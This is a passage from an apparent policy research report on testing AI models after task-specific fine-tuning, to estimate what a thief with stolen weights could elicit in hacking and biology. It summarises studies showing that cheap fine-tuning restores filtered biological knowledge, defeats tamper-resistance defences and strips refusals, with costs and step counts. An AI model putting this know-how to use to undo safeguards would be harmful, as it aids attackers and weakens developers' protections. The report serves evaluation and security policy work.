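Fine-tuning raised the number of challenges Qwen3-32B solved from 71 to 108 out of 323, a gain of 11.4 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is about 3.5 points, so chance is a poor explanation for it. Qwen2.5-32B gained 4.6 points, which could more easily be due to chance. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B still failed most of the harder challenges, solving only 13.5% of the university ones and 17.5% of the professional ones, compared with 82.4% of the high-school ones.

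SWE-agent-LM-7B, which other researchers had already fine-tuned for software engineering, gained the most. It failed every challenge before the new training, while Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of the same size, solved a third of the high-school challenges without any extra training. The new training therefore probably fixed SWE-agent-LM-7B's trouble working with the scaffolding, the kind of failure METR calls spurious. The two models finished almost level, at 16.7% and 16.8%, although SWE-agent-LM-7B had gained nearly three times as much. A large gain can simply mean that the model started badly, so a developer worried about theft should pay more attention to the final score.

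*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a twentieth as much data as *Cyber-Zero*. The data consisted of 486 successful attempts by models at real, running challenges instead of simulated ones, collected after removing three challenges that overlapped with the tests. The best model, with 32 billion weights, solved 31.9% of the same three test collections and came within 1.5 points, or about five challenges, of the *Cyber-Zero* result. The largest gain from fine-tuning was 9.9 points.

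Real challenges may produce better examples than simulated ones. A few hundred examples may also be enough to bring out most of what such training can, which would suggest that much of the ability was latent. The two datasets differ in too many ways for the comparison to settle this.

In both studies, the training examples came from other capable models. Zhuo and colleagues report that their best *Cyber-Zero* model roughly matched DeepSeek-V3-0324, the model that generated its training data. Someone with a weaker model can make such gains by training on a stronger model's outputs, but a thief who already has one of the best models can't count on them.

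The *Cyber-Zero* baseline was also weak. The models that had not been fine-tuned got one attempt with standard instructions, and no one searched for better prompts. Some of the gain might therefore have been possible without changing the weights.

### Fine-tuning and prompting on the same budget

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, compared training and prompting at equal cost. They assumed an attacker with eight hours of H100 chip time, which costs less than $36, and no help from a stronger model. They tested Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight programming model, on 36 held-out high-school cybersecurity challenges, and it solved 58% of them on a single attempt.

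The attacker can use the eight hours in several ways. Repeating the same prompt allows up to 33 tries at each challenge. Prompt refinement, in which the model rewrites its instructions after each failure, allows up to 15. Self-training means fine-tuning the model on its own successes. Wei and colleagues ran the model once on each of 54 separate practice challenges, then fine-tuned it on the 33 successful attempts. Collecting the attempts, training and testing took 7.1 hours, and the full eight hours allowed at most three tries per challenge.

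Prompt refinement was the most successful use of the budget, raising the score from 58% to over 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%. But the 58% is for a single attempt, while the higher figure counts a challenge as solved if any of several attempts succeeded. Part of the improvement therefore comes from retrying, which helps an attacker but does not make the model more skilled.

Self-training made the model more skilled. After five passes through the 33 attempts, it beat the original model on the held-out challenges whenever both had the same number of tries. After ten passes, its solutions were less varied, and it did worse when it had many tries. A thief who can retry freely could therefore get worse results by training too long on too little data.

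The ranking of the methods depends on the small budget. Self-training used most of the eight hours before the attacker reached any target, whereas prompt refinement used none of them in advance. But the attacker only has to train the model once and can then use it on every later target, while refinement starts again each time. For a thief with a million dollars of computing, 7.1 hours is negligible, and they could also train the model first and then refine its prompts.

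Refining prompts also requires a target that the attacker can reset after each failure. Wei and colleagues assume that the attacker gets only one real attempt at a target that reacts, such as a login page that locks the account. The attacker then has more reason to improve the model beforehand on practice material.

With only 36 challenges, the test is too small to rank similar methods reliably. The baseline alone has a standard error of about 8 points. As in OpenAI's hacking test, the published intervals account for variation between attempts but not for the choice of challenges.

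### Restoring knowledge left out of pre-training

A model can also do badly because its developer removed dangerous material from the pre-training data. Using models smaller than gpt-oss, researchers have tested how much of the missing knowledge a model can learn if it is later trained on that material.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on the unfiltered text. For the others, filters removed documents related to biological threats. The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Models can often guess the answers from the wording, and always choosing the longest option scores 46%, so O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that three other models could answer from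 the answer options alone.

On the remaining 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the two main filtered models scored 34.7% and 33.9%. Random guessing would score 25%. Filtering had therefore removed about half of what the unfiltered model knew beyond guessing:

(43.2 − 34.7) / (43.2 − 25) ≈ 47%
(43.2 − 33.9) / (43.2 − 25) ≈ 51%

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on 24,453 biology papers, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They describe them as substantially resistant to this training, and more than ten times as resistant as models with safeguards added after pre-training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) describe the same experiment less favourably in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They say the models regain the lost performance within those 10,000 steps, and that one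 training run costs about $50.

O'Brien and colleagues plot the scores during training but do not give the exact numbers, so it is hard to say how complete the recovery was. The disagreement hardly matters for a well-funded thief, because if 10,000 steps were not enough, ten times as many would cost about $500. O'Brien and colleagues say that 10,000 steps is not a very large amount.

O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be a greater obstacle than computing. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and they think a suitable training set could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. Their own experiment avoided this problem by using an existing collection of papers, some of which had been used to write test questions. The questions were new to the models, but the training material matched them unusually well, so a thief with a less suitable collection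 might recover less.

Extra practice on ordinary multiple-choice questions raised the scores of filtered and unfiltered models alike by about two points, so unfamiliarity with the format does not explain the filtered models' low scores. But training on deliberately false biology also often raised the filtered models' scores, which makes the scores hard to interpret because false documents can't teach correct facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the biological vocabulary helped the models guess, and some of the apparent recovery after training on real papers could have the same cause.

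Prompting can partly make up for knowledge that was filtered out. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models performed well. A thief with a library of relevant papers might get much of what they need by giving the model a search tool, but O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could use the same tool without the model. Fine-tuning may still be worthwhile if a task needs background knowledge that no single passage contains.

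### Protein and genome models

Maiwald and colleagues ran a better-controlled version of the experiment, comparing each filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one. They used protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids as ordinary language models learn from text. The models had between 8 million and 3 billion weights. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting missing parts of viral proteins but hardly changed their performance on other proteins. The largest model also became worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins.

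Fine-tuning on the missing sequences brought the models back to the level of their unfiltered twins. For the largest model, full recovery on the first task took 12 to 20 H100-hours, or $47 to $79. Recovery on mutations took roughly a third of the computing. The cost rose with size, from 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs at 150 million weights to 14–24 exaFLOPs at 3 billion, where an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations. Even so, full recovery was cheap compared with the original training. A common estimate of training effort is six operations per weight per token, and these models trained on about 315 billion tokens:

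6 × 3 billion × 315 billion ≈ 5,700 exaFLOPs
24 / 5,700 ≈ 0.4%

A thief who had the sequences could therefore undo the filtering using less than half a per cent of the original computing. In the model with 650 million weights, closing the gap on viral proteins worsened performance on other proteins by less than a tenth of the improvement on viral ones.

These results may not apply to a general language model asked for help in a laboratory. A sequence model does a much narrower job, and the removed sequences were exactly the right training data. Most of the loss from filtering was in one family of viruses, so the recovery shows little about the others.

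Evo 2, the best-known genome model in this field, was trained on data that left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals and plants. Maiwald and colleagues report that Black and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on the excluded genomes in 2025 and improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. Nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filtering, so the experiment doesn't show what share of the lost ability fine-tuning restored.

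### Attempts to make a model resist fine-tuning

Developers can also try to change the finished model so that further training fails. If that worked, a thief would gain little from the weights. In 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues reported in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that their method, TAR, withstood hundreds of fine-tuning steps.

Later tests are less encouraging. In *TamperTest*, Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) fine-tuned eleven open-weight models for 500 steps and measured them every 100 steps. They multiplied the share of WMDP-Bio questions each model got wrong by its accuracy on general tests, so a model could do well only if it lacked dangerous knowledge and remained useful. The TAR model came last. Its safety score averaged 0.917 over the run, meaning it answered only about 8% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, while random guessing would get 25%. Its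 score on the general tests was only 0.144. The model had probably stopped giving usable answers, which would protect against misuse but also make it not worth releasing.

Zloczower and colleagues tested six other defences on four open-weight models by training for longer, with three passes through 9,000 harmful examples in each run. In all 72 runs, training made the model more willing to give harmful answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished almost as harmful as the undefended one. However, one defence kept harmfulness low on one model, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general abilities.

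Their experiment measured willingness to help, not skill, so it shows how easily a thief could get a helpful-only model but gives little evidence of what task-specific training would add. It also shows why testers should not stop early. If a protected model shows no gain after a few hundred training steps, the protection may only have delayed the gain.

Filtering pre-training data holds up better against fine-tuning than defences added after pre-training. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit-breaking, one of those later defences. It left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged, presumably because they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

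### Putting different gains on one scale

A gain of ten points on a hacking test can't be compared directly with a gain of ten points in biology. One alternative is the performance gap recovered, which measures how far fine-tuning moves a model towards a stronger one:

gap recovered = (fine-tuned score − original score) / (stronger model's score − original score)

Kaunismaa and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that fine-tuning closed about 40% of the gap in chemistry between open-weight models and an unrestricted leading model.

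The same percentage can describe gains of very different sizes. In a hypothetical case, a model that rises from 20 to 40 when the stronger model scores 70 has recovered 40% of the gap, and so has a model that rises from 60 to 62 when the stronger model scores 65. The measure also depends on which stronger model the tester chooses, and a developer whose own model is the strongest available can't use it. The biology training recovered about 19% of the gap between gpt-oss and o3 on ProtocolQA.

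In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed another measure, the compute-equivalent gain. It is how many times more computing the original training would have needed to match the improvement from an enhancement such as fine-tuning. The *Cyber-Zero* scores give a rough example. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B solved 23.2% of the challenges, slightly more than the 22.0% that Qwen3-32B solved without fine-tuning. If both models were originally trained on the same amount of text, the larger one needed about four times the computing, so fine-tuning the smaller model was equivalent to at least roughly a fourfold increase.

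This measure is unreliable where larger models do not score much better than smaller ones. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B beat Qwen3-14B by less than two points, so a small error in either score would greatly change the estimate. The fine-tuned Qwen3-14B scored 29.1%, higher than any model in the series without fine-tuning, so converting its gain into an equivalent increase in model size would require guessing how a still larger model would score.

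### Why the gains differ

The table compares the main experiments. The computing figures for the two studies by Zhuo and colleagues are rough estimates that assume every training example had the maximum length of 32,768 tokens.

| Study | Model | Training data | Computing | Starting point | Result | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B-Coder | 33 of its own successful attempts | 7.1 H100-hours, with testing | 58% on one attempt | Beats the untrained model with equal tries, but not prompt refinement at equal cost | Yes |
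| Zhuo and colleagues, *Cyber-Zero* | Qwen3-32B | 9,464 simulated attempts | About 100 H100-hours | 22.0%, with a standard prompt | 33.4% | Yes |
| Zhuo and colleagues, CTF-Dojo | Qwen3-32B | 486 attempts on running challenges | About 5 H100-hours | One attempt per challenge | 31.9% | Yes |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Filtered models with 6.9 billion weights | 24,453 biology papers | About 10 H200-hours per run | About 34%, against 43% unfiltered | Slow recovery, of disputed extent | Questions yes, but not all their source papers |
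| Maiwald and colleagues | Filtered protein model with 3 billion weights | The missing viral sequences | 12–20 H100-hours | Filtered model, which takes no written instructions | Full recovery | Yes |

Even the most expensive of these runs would cost about $450 at Nebius's October price, excluding the cost of producing the training data. That is less than 0.05% of a million-dollar budget. The results show what a hobbyist with good data could achieve, and none of them comes near the limit of what a state could achieve.

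Fine-tuning helped most clearly where the training data supplied something the model lacked and could not easily get from a prompt. The protein models' original training data did not include the viral sequences, and the smaller Qwen models learned from examples produced by more capable models. Prompting compared best with fine-tuning on short hacking challenges, where the model could check its answer and try again, and on biology questions whose answer was in a document the tester could supply.

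Earlier training also seems to matter. The Qwen models probably had more to learn about working through a long challenge than gpt-oss, which had already been trained extensively on long tasks. This would suggest that leading reasoning models, which get a lot of reinforcement learning before release, gain less from a small fine-tuning run.

But newer models don't always gain less. After training on the same *Cyber-Zero* examples, Qwen3-32B gained 11.4 points and the older Qwen2.5-32B only 4.6, although they started at about the same level. All the language models in the table are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The leading models may already do well on the practice challenges, which would leave little room for their scores to rise, but fine-tuning may still improve them a lot on a specialised task that their developers never trained them on.

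## From test score to risk estimate for a stolen model

A developer that has fine-tuned its model for a dangerous task and measured the result still has to decide how closely to guard the weights. To do so, it also has to judge how well the model would do the real task, how much it would help thieves, how likely a theft is, and how much harm would follow.

### The steps between a score and harm

| Step | What the developer needs to know | What TSFT contributes |
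|---|---|---|
| Stand-in tasks | How often the model succeeds on held-out test tasks | A direct measurement, for a thief who can train the model |
| Real task | Whether success on the test carries over to the dangerous work | Little, unless the stand-ins closely resemble that work |
| Human uplift | How much better people do with the model than without it | The right model to use in a trial, but not the result |
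| Theft | How likely someone is to take the weights | Nothing |
| Harm | How many people would use the model, how often, and with what damage | Nothing directly |

A test score is an uncertain guide even to how well a model would do the real task. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of a model that answers 60% of a set of cybersecurity questions correctly. It will probably do about as well on more questions from the same set, but it may do better or worse on the tasks in a real attack, which don't come from that set. Fine-tuning can make this problem worse. A model trained on laboratory protocols with planted mistakes may become much better at finding planted mistakes and only slightly better at finding real ones.

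One way to connect scores to real attacks is to ask experts. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, showed cybersecurity experts five hacking challenges of increasing difficulty. For each one, the experts assumed it was the hardest challenge a model could solve and estimated the chance that a criminal group using the model would succeed in creating malware. Starting from a 25% chance without a model, they raised the estimate to 30–35% for the models of the time and to 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest challenges. In this small pilot study, only seven experts answered every question, they disagreed widely, and the researchers discarded the answers of two who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

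A developer could use the same method twice, once with the hardest challenge its prompted model can solve and once with the hardest its fine-tuned model can solve. The difference between the two estimates would show how much the fine-tuning would help an attacker. The pilot's estimates assume that the attacker already has access to the model, so they leave out the chance of getting access, which for a stolen model is the chance of theft.

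In a larger study of nine kinds of cyberattack, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculated expected yearly damage from four factors:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stolen model would reach five criminal groups. Each makes four attempts a year, and a successful attack causes $10 million of damage. The model raises their chance of success from 25% to 35%:

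Without the model: 5 × 4 × 0.25 × $10 million = $50 million
With the model: 5 × 4 × 0.35 × $10 million = $70 million

The theft would add $20 million of damage a year. If the chance of theft is 10%, the expected added damage is $2 million. Better security that cut the chance to 2% would reduce that by $1.6 million. A capability threshold can't provide this comparison. Murray and colleagues object that developers who rely on thresholds never measure risk, so they can't tell how much their protections reduce it.

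TSFT helps estimate only the 35% in this calculation. If the model also let each group make 12 attempts a year instead of four, the added damage would be $160 million, and no test score would have reflected the extra attempts. In the larger study, Murray and colleagues found that all four factors contributed to the increase in risk and that none was consistently the most important. Their nine experts also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about chances of success. TSFT therefore improves one of the better-understood parts of the estimate. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and the same caution applies to figures produced by putting a TSFT score into such a formula.

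### Two scores for two decisions

Most developers compare a score with a threshold instead of calculating expected damage, so the method of testing can change the verdict. In the invented biology test, the best prompted version found 18 of 40 mistakes (45%) and the task-specific version found 24 (60%). If the developer's policy requires stronger protection for any model that scores at least 55% (22 mistakes), only the task-specific version reaches the threshold, although both versions come from the same model.

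Each verdict applies to a different decision. Customers who get around the refusals but can't train the model could reach about 45%, so the prompted score gives no reason to add stronger filters to the service. A thief could train the model to reach about 60%. The developer could therefore reasonably open its service with ordinary safeguards and still move the weights to a more secure system.

With only 40 tasks, chance could have produced either verdict. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 60% for the prompted version and from about 45% to 75% for the task-specific version, so both include the 55% threshold. A model whose true rate of finding such mistakes was 60% would score below 55% in about one test in five. A model whose true rate was exactly 55% would find 18 or fewer about 13% of the time, and 24 or more about 32% of the time.

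A cautious developer could treat a model as dangerous unless its whole interval lies below the threshold. Under that rule, even the prompted version would need stronger protection. Writing more tasks would narrow the intervals. With 400 tasks and the same percentages, the prompted version's interval would run from 40% to 50%, and the task-specific version's from just over 55% to 65%. The cautious rule makes more sense for guarding the weights than for running the service, because a developer can add filters later if it has underestimated its customers, but it can't get back a stolen copy.

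### When a score is an upper or a lower bound

Unless chance or leaked answers have inflated it, a score is a lower bound on what a model can do, because someone may find a better method. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from hacking. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one class of software flaws in a public test. With new scaffolding from a Google project called Naptime and no change to its weights, the same model exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. A developer that had fine-tuned the model but kept the original scaffolding could have badly underestimated what it could do.

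However, the developer only needs to know the most that a particular thief could get from the model, not the most that anyone ever could. A TSFT score is a reasonable upper bound for that thief if the tester had better data and tools, more computing power and more skill, and if the test tasks were no harder than the real ones. A large AI company can probably meet these conditions when it imitates an amateur or a small criminal group.

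It is harder to put an upper limit on what a state could make a stolen model do. The *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer might argue that its model can't carry out serious cyberattacks, mentions that a state may have a private database of software flaws that the testers lack. The template recommends that developers document how they tried to draw out the model's capabilities, and have independent reviewers examine this work along with transcripts of individual runs.

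Theft also removes an advantage that testers usually have. Barnett and Thiergart note that testers can make up for outsiders' greater persistence by using methods outsiders don't have, such as fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model's score is therefore a generous estimate of what a customer could do by prompting. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model too, so the score is not a generous estimate of what they could do.

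The score can also be too high or too low if the stand-in tasks are easier or harder than the real one. A narrow hacking exercise may rule out approaches that a real attacker could use, which would make its score too low. In biology, answering a question about a protocol is usually easier than carrying it out, so the score may overstate success at the real task. For a new kind of attack, testers may have no examples to train the model on.

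A score near 100% can't set an upper bound on a model's ability, because the model might also solve harder tasks. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, distinguishes between exploring what a model can do and giving it progressively harder tasks until it begins to fail. Only the second supports a claim about the limits of its ability. Painter, METR's policy director, expected those limits to become difficult to find for almost every danger, since models were catching up with the hardest tasks that testers could write. Fine-tuning makes this happen sooner because it raises scores on the same tasks, so a test that is hard enough for a prompted model may be too easy once the model is fine-tuned for the task.

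### How much elicitation is enough

In Google DeepMind's safety strategy, Shah and colleagues define the aim of elicitation as finding the score that a motivated bad actor could probably reach with a comparable amount of fine-tuning, prompting and computing. They point out that testers can always improve the score somehow, so the work has no natural end, and conclude that "it remains an open question how much elicitation effort is appropriate".

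The definition suggests matching the attacker's effort. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' policies, quotes one policy that does this by requiring testers to extrapolate their resources to those of the attackers it considers relevant. The reviewers gave the policy 75% for this part but wanted more detail about the assumed resources and the computing used for fine-tuning, much as METR did with OpenAI. Matching a state's effort is hard because its capabilities are largely secret. The developer must also choose which attacker to match, and can get a lower score by choosing a weak one.

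The developer could instead put in more effort than the attacker would, counting the quality of the work as well as the amount. Shah and colleagues call this approach probably too conservative and a poor use of effort that could go into improving safety. Their objection is weaker for theft by small groups. The hacking and biology runs described earlier cost no more than about $450 each in computing, so a large company can easily outspend a hobbyist, though it can't count on outdoing a state.

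A third approach is to skip the fine-tuning and add a safety margin to the prompted score. In the invented test, the prompted version needs another 10 points to reach the threshold, so the verdict depends on the size of the margin. OpenAI's biology training added at most 4.6 points to gpt-oss on any test. Using 4.6 points as the margin would leave the invented model at 49.6%, below the threshold. *Cyber-Zero*'s training on hacking challenges added 11.4 points to Qwen3-32B, and using that figure would put the invented model at 56.4%, above the threshold. Neither figure comes from the model the developer wants to protect, and Qwen's baseline was weak, which probably inflated its gain. A fixed margin also makes little sense near the top of the scale, because a model that scores 95% can't gain another 11 points.

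Developers already use safety buffers for another purpose. They can't test constantly, as Shah and colleagues explain, so they set a warning score that a model should reach some months, or some amount of training, before it reaches the dangerous level. This buffer allows for improvement in future models and gives developers time to prepare their protections. A developer that relies on prompting also needs the margin discussed here, which allows for ability that the test missed in the current model.

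The best use of a margin is probably to cover the time between fine-tuning tests. A developer could run TSFT on each major new model, measure how far the TSFT score exceeds the score from good prompting, and add that difference to the prompted scores of minor updates. To account for state attackers, the developer would need to add a further allowance to the TSFT score, and nobody has good evidence for how large that allowance should be.

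### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total harm people could do with the stolen model, and marginal risk is only the harm the model adds. OpenAI based its case for releasing gpt-oss on marginal risk. Painter reports that companies often ask whether dangerous-capability tests measure marginal risk or only show that a model can do something people can already do with a search engine.

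The most important alternative to a stolen model is an open-weight one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. On its index, which combines many tests, the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The four-month estimate is generous to open-weight models because it counts one as having caught up if its score was not significantly worse than the older closed model's. When Epoch AI required a score at least as high, the lag grew to six months.

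The lag appears to be longer in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months as of October 2026. AISI had earlier found a lag of four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). These estimates may all be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, although faults in how outside companies run the open models may have inflated its estimate.

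If these lags hold, someone who steals a leading model on its release day has an advantage over people with free models for perhaps four to eight months. A hacking group could do a lot of damage in that time, but a state that needs a year of laboratory work might not finish before anyone could download an equally good model. The advantage would last longer if the thief took an unreleased model. Epoch AI notes that its estimate may be too low because leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models.

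To measure the marginal risk of theft, a developer also has to fine-tune the best open-weight model, which the thief could use instead. Suppose that model scores 40% on the invented biology test with good prompting and 52% after the same training. The stolen model's 60% then gives the thief an advantage of 8 points. Comparing the 60% with the open-weight model's prompted score would overstate the advantage as 20 points. If a new open-weight model released a few months later also reached 60% after training, the stolen model would give the thief no advantage on this test, but it would still be above the 55% threshold and as dangerous as before.

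A developer would be justified in guarding its weights less closely only if the free model matched its own on the dangerous task, and an average over many tests can't establish that. Free models can also be dangerous in their own right. Epoch AI reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

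Even a short delay has some value. AISI describes the lag in hacking ability as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar models without safeguards. A theft would take that time away. An estimate of marginal risk made a year later would not include this loss, because by then everyone would have a comparable model.

Judging only by marginal risk can also lead every developer to take fewer precautions. Painter describes a company that believes dangerous models are already widely available, so exceeding its own safety limits would add no risk. Early proposals for safety policies let such a company continue if it told the authorities how high the overall risk had become and pressed for government action. A developer that reports both marginal and overall risk would at least make that situation visible.

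### From a better model to a more capable person

So far the comparison has been between models, but in biology a person still has to do the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial mentioned earlier, which tested how much models help with that work. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They received safety training but no instruction in the work itself, and had to choose their own methods and materials.

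The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that stood in for more dangerous ones. Four people with models (5.2%) completed the sequence, compared with five people without them (6.6%).

Too few people finished for this result to show that the models were useless. The true success rate with models could have been anywhere from about a quarter of the rate without them to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

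The participants with models did somewhat better at individual stages, with a higher success rate at 21 of the 22 that the researchers tracked. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without models, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

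The models' test scores would have suggested a much larger effect. One of the models was o3, a version of which had easily outscored an 80th-percentile expert on OpenAI's test of practical laboratory knowledge. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

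Nobody had fine-tuned the models for these tasks. Training might have helped most with assembling DNA, where the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. It would probably have helped less with skills that people learn by watching and practising. A gain of 15 points on a written test could therefore mean a large improvement in one part of the work and almost none in another. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

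The people in the trial were also unlike most groups that could steal and train a leading model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the same model creates very different risks for a novice, an expert and a state, because they start with different skills and equipment. A state laboratory has trained staff who can spot bad advice and carry out good advice, so it might benefit from a fine-tuned model that doesn't help a novice.

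CSIS also cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Writing a protocol is closer than laboratory work to what TSFT measures, but as with the computer-based trial mentioned earlier, the uplift may not carry over to the laboratory.

A trial could measure how much fine-tuning helps people by giving one group the helpful-only model and another the task-specific version. If 6.6% of people succeed without extra help, the trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as Hong and colleagues had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. It could be smaller if it also counted people who reached the intermediate stages, because many more people do.

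## What developers and regulators require, and what has been done

A trial like that needs a task-specific version of a leading model, and normally only the model's developer can make one. Steven Adler compared the leading companies in 2025 and found that only OpenAI had committed to testing such versions. OpenAI made the commitment in December 2023 and narrowed it considerably about sixteen months later.

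### The promise of 2023

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, OpenAI (2023) promised to test its models with tailored prompts, as well as "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector without any mitigations in place". A misuse vector is a way of doing harm with the model, and mitigations are safeguards such as refusals. The promise covered four dangers: hacking, persuasion, models that act on their own, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

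A model that scored "high" or "critical" without its safeguards needed security designed to prevent theft of the weights. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or lower with the safeguards on.

OpenAI promised to run these tests before, during and after training, including whenever a model's effective compute had more than doubled. Effective compute is a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips. Suppose it grows eightfold between two releases, which is three doublings. With four dangers to test at each doubling, a literal reading of the promise requires a dozen rounds of fine-tuning:

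3 doublings × 4 dangers = 12 rounds

Each danger also needs its own training data and held-out tasks. This may help explain why the promise was hard to keep.

### What OpenAI reported

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024, it said it had tested the model with and without safeguards, using custom fine-tuning. It rated GPT-4o no higher than "medium" for any of the four dangers. But it had not yet published the scorecard that its framework promised, so outsiders couldn't tell which tasks it had trained the model on or how far the scores had risen.

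There was less public evidence for the reasoning models that followed. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had run its tailored tests only on older, less capable models. In its safety report for o3-mini, a reasoning model, OpenAI said that GPT-4o could solve a particular biology task after fine-tuning, but it gave no such result for o3-mini.

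A result for GPT-4o is weak evidence about o3-mini, because the same training can help two models by very different amounts, as it did in *Cyber-Zero*.

When a safety report contains no fine-tuning result, the company may have skipped the test or kept the result private. Companies keep some safety work private, including the biology thresholds that METR asked OpenAI to publish. The Financial Times's report that OpenAI had not tested its newer models in this way is therefore stronger evidence of a skipped test than a missing result would be.

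### Adler's case for the method

Adler had helped create the testing he was criticising. In *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he says he led OpenAI's work on dangerous-capability tests with a colleague, Rosie Campbell, and worked on the 2023 framework as a member of the company's governance team.

*AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* argues that companies underestimate the risks of their models because they don't test versions trained for a dangerous ability, such as designing new biological weapons. It says every leading company should test such versions. It praises OpenAI for promising to do so, but says it was unclear from the company's public reports whether OpenAI was keeping the promise. For companies unwilling or unable to go that far, it proposes "middle-ground improvements".

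Developers could improve their testing without any new training by including the specialised versions of a model that they already have. When a reader pointed out that nobody has yet built the most capable version of a model when it is released, because people keep improving the scaffolding, Adler agreed that scaffolding matters. He added that companies sometimes already have versions specialised for a particular field, which might well outperform the general model, and that they don't seem to test those either.

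Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked with Adler at OpenAI, said he was surprised and sad that task-specific fine-tuning was still not normal practice. He recalled warning, when his team began promoting dangerous-capability tests in 2022, that the work would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of it. He said everyone agreed, and they settled on weaker methods for the time being. This is one person's recollection, but it is consistent with the promise OpenAI published in 2023.

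Adler also took his doubts to the Financial Times. He said that if OpenAI was not following through, "the public deserves to know", as quoted by Outsource Accelerator. Johannes Heidecke, who led safety systems at OpenAI, replied to the newspaper's wider criticism that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also maintained that it followed best practice and documented its methods openly, although the industry had no common standard requiring fine-tuning. However, OpenAI had set its own standard in 2023, which was still in force.

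### The revision of April 2025

OpenAI replaced the framework on April 15, 2025, days after the Financial Times's report. In the new version, OpenAI aims to approximate "the full capability that the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract". Testers use the model's strongest settings, the best available scaffolding and a version that almost never refuses. Fine-tuning appears only as an example of matching the test to the access outsiders will have: "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released".

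The table compares what the two versions require in different situations.

| Situation | 2023 framework | 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI plans to release the weights | Test fine-tuned versions for each danger | Match the test to outsiders' access, with fine-tuning as the stated example |
| Customers will be able to fine-tune the model | The same | Assess the model again if this makes the earlier assessment out of date, and match the test to customers' access |
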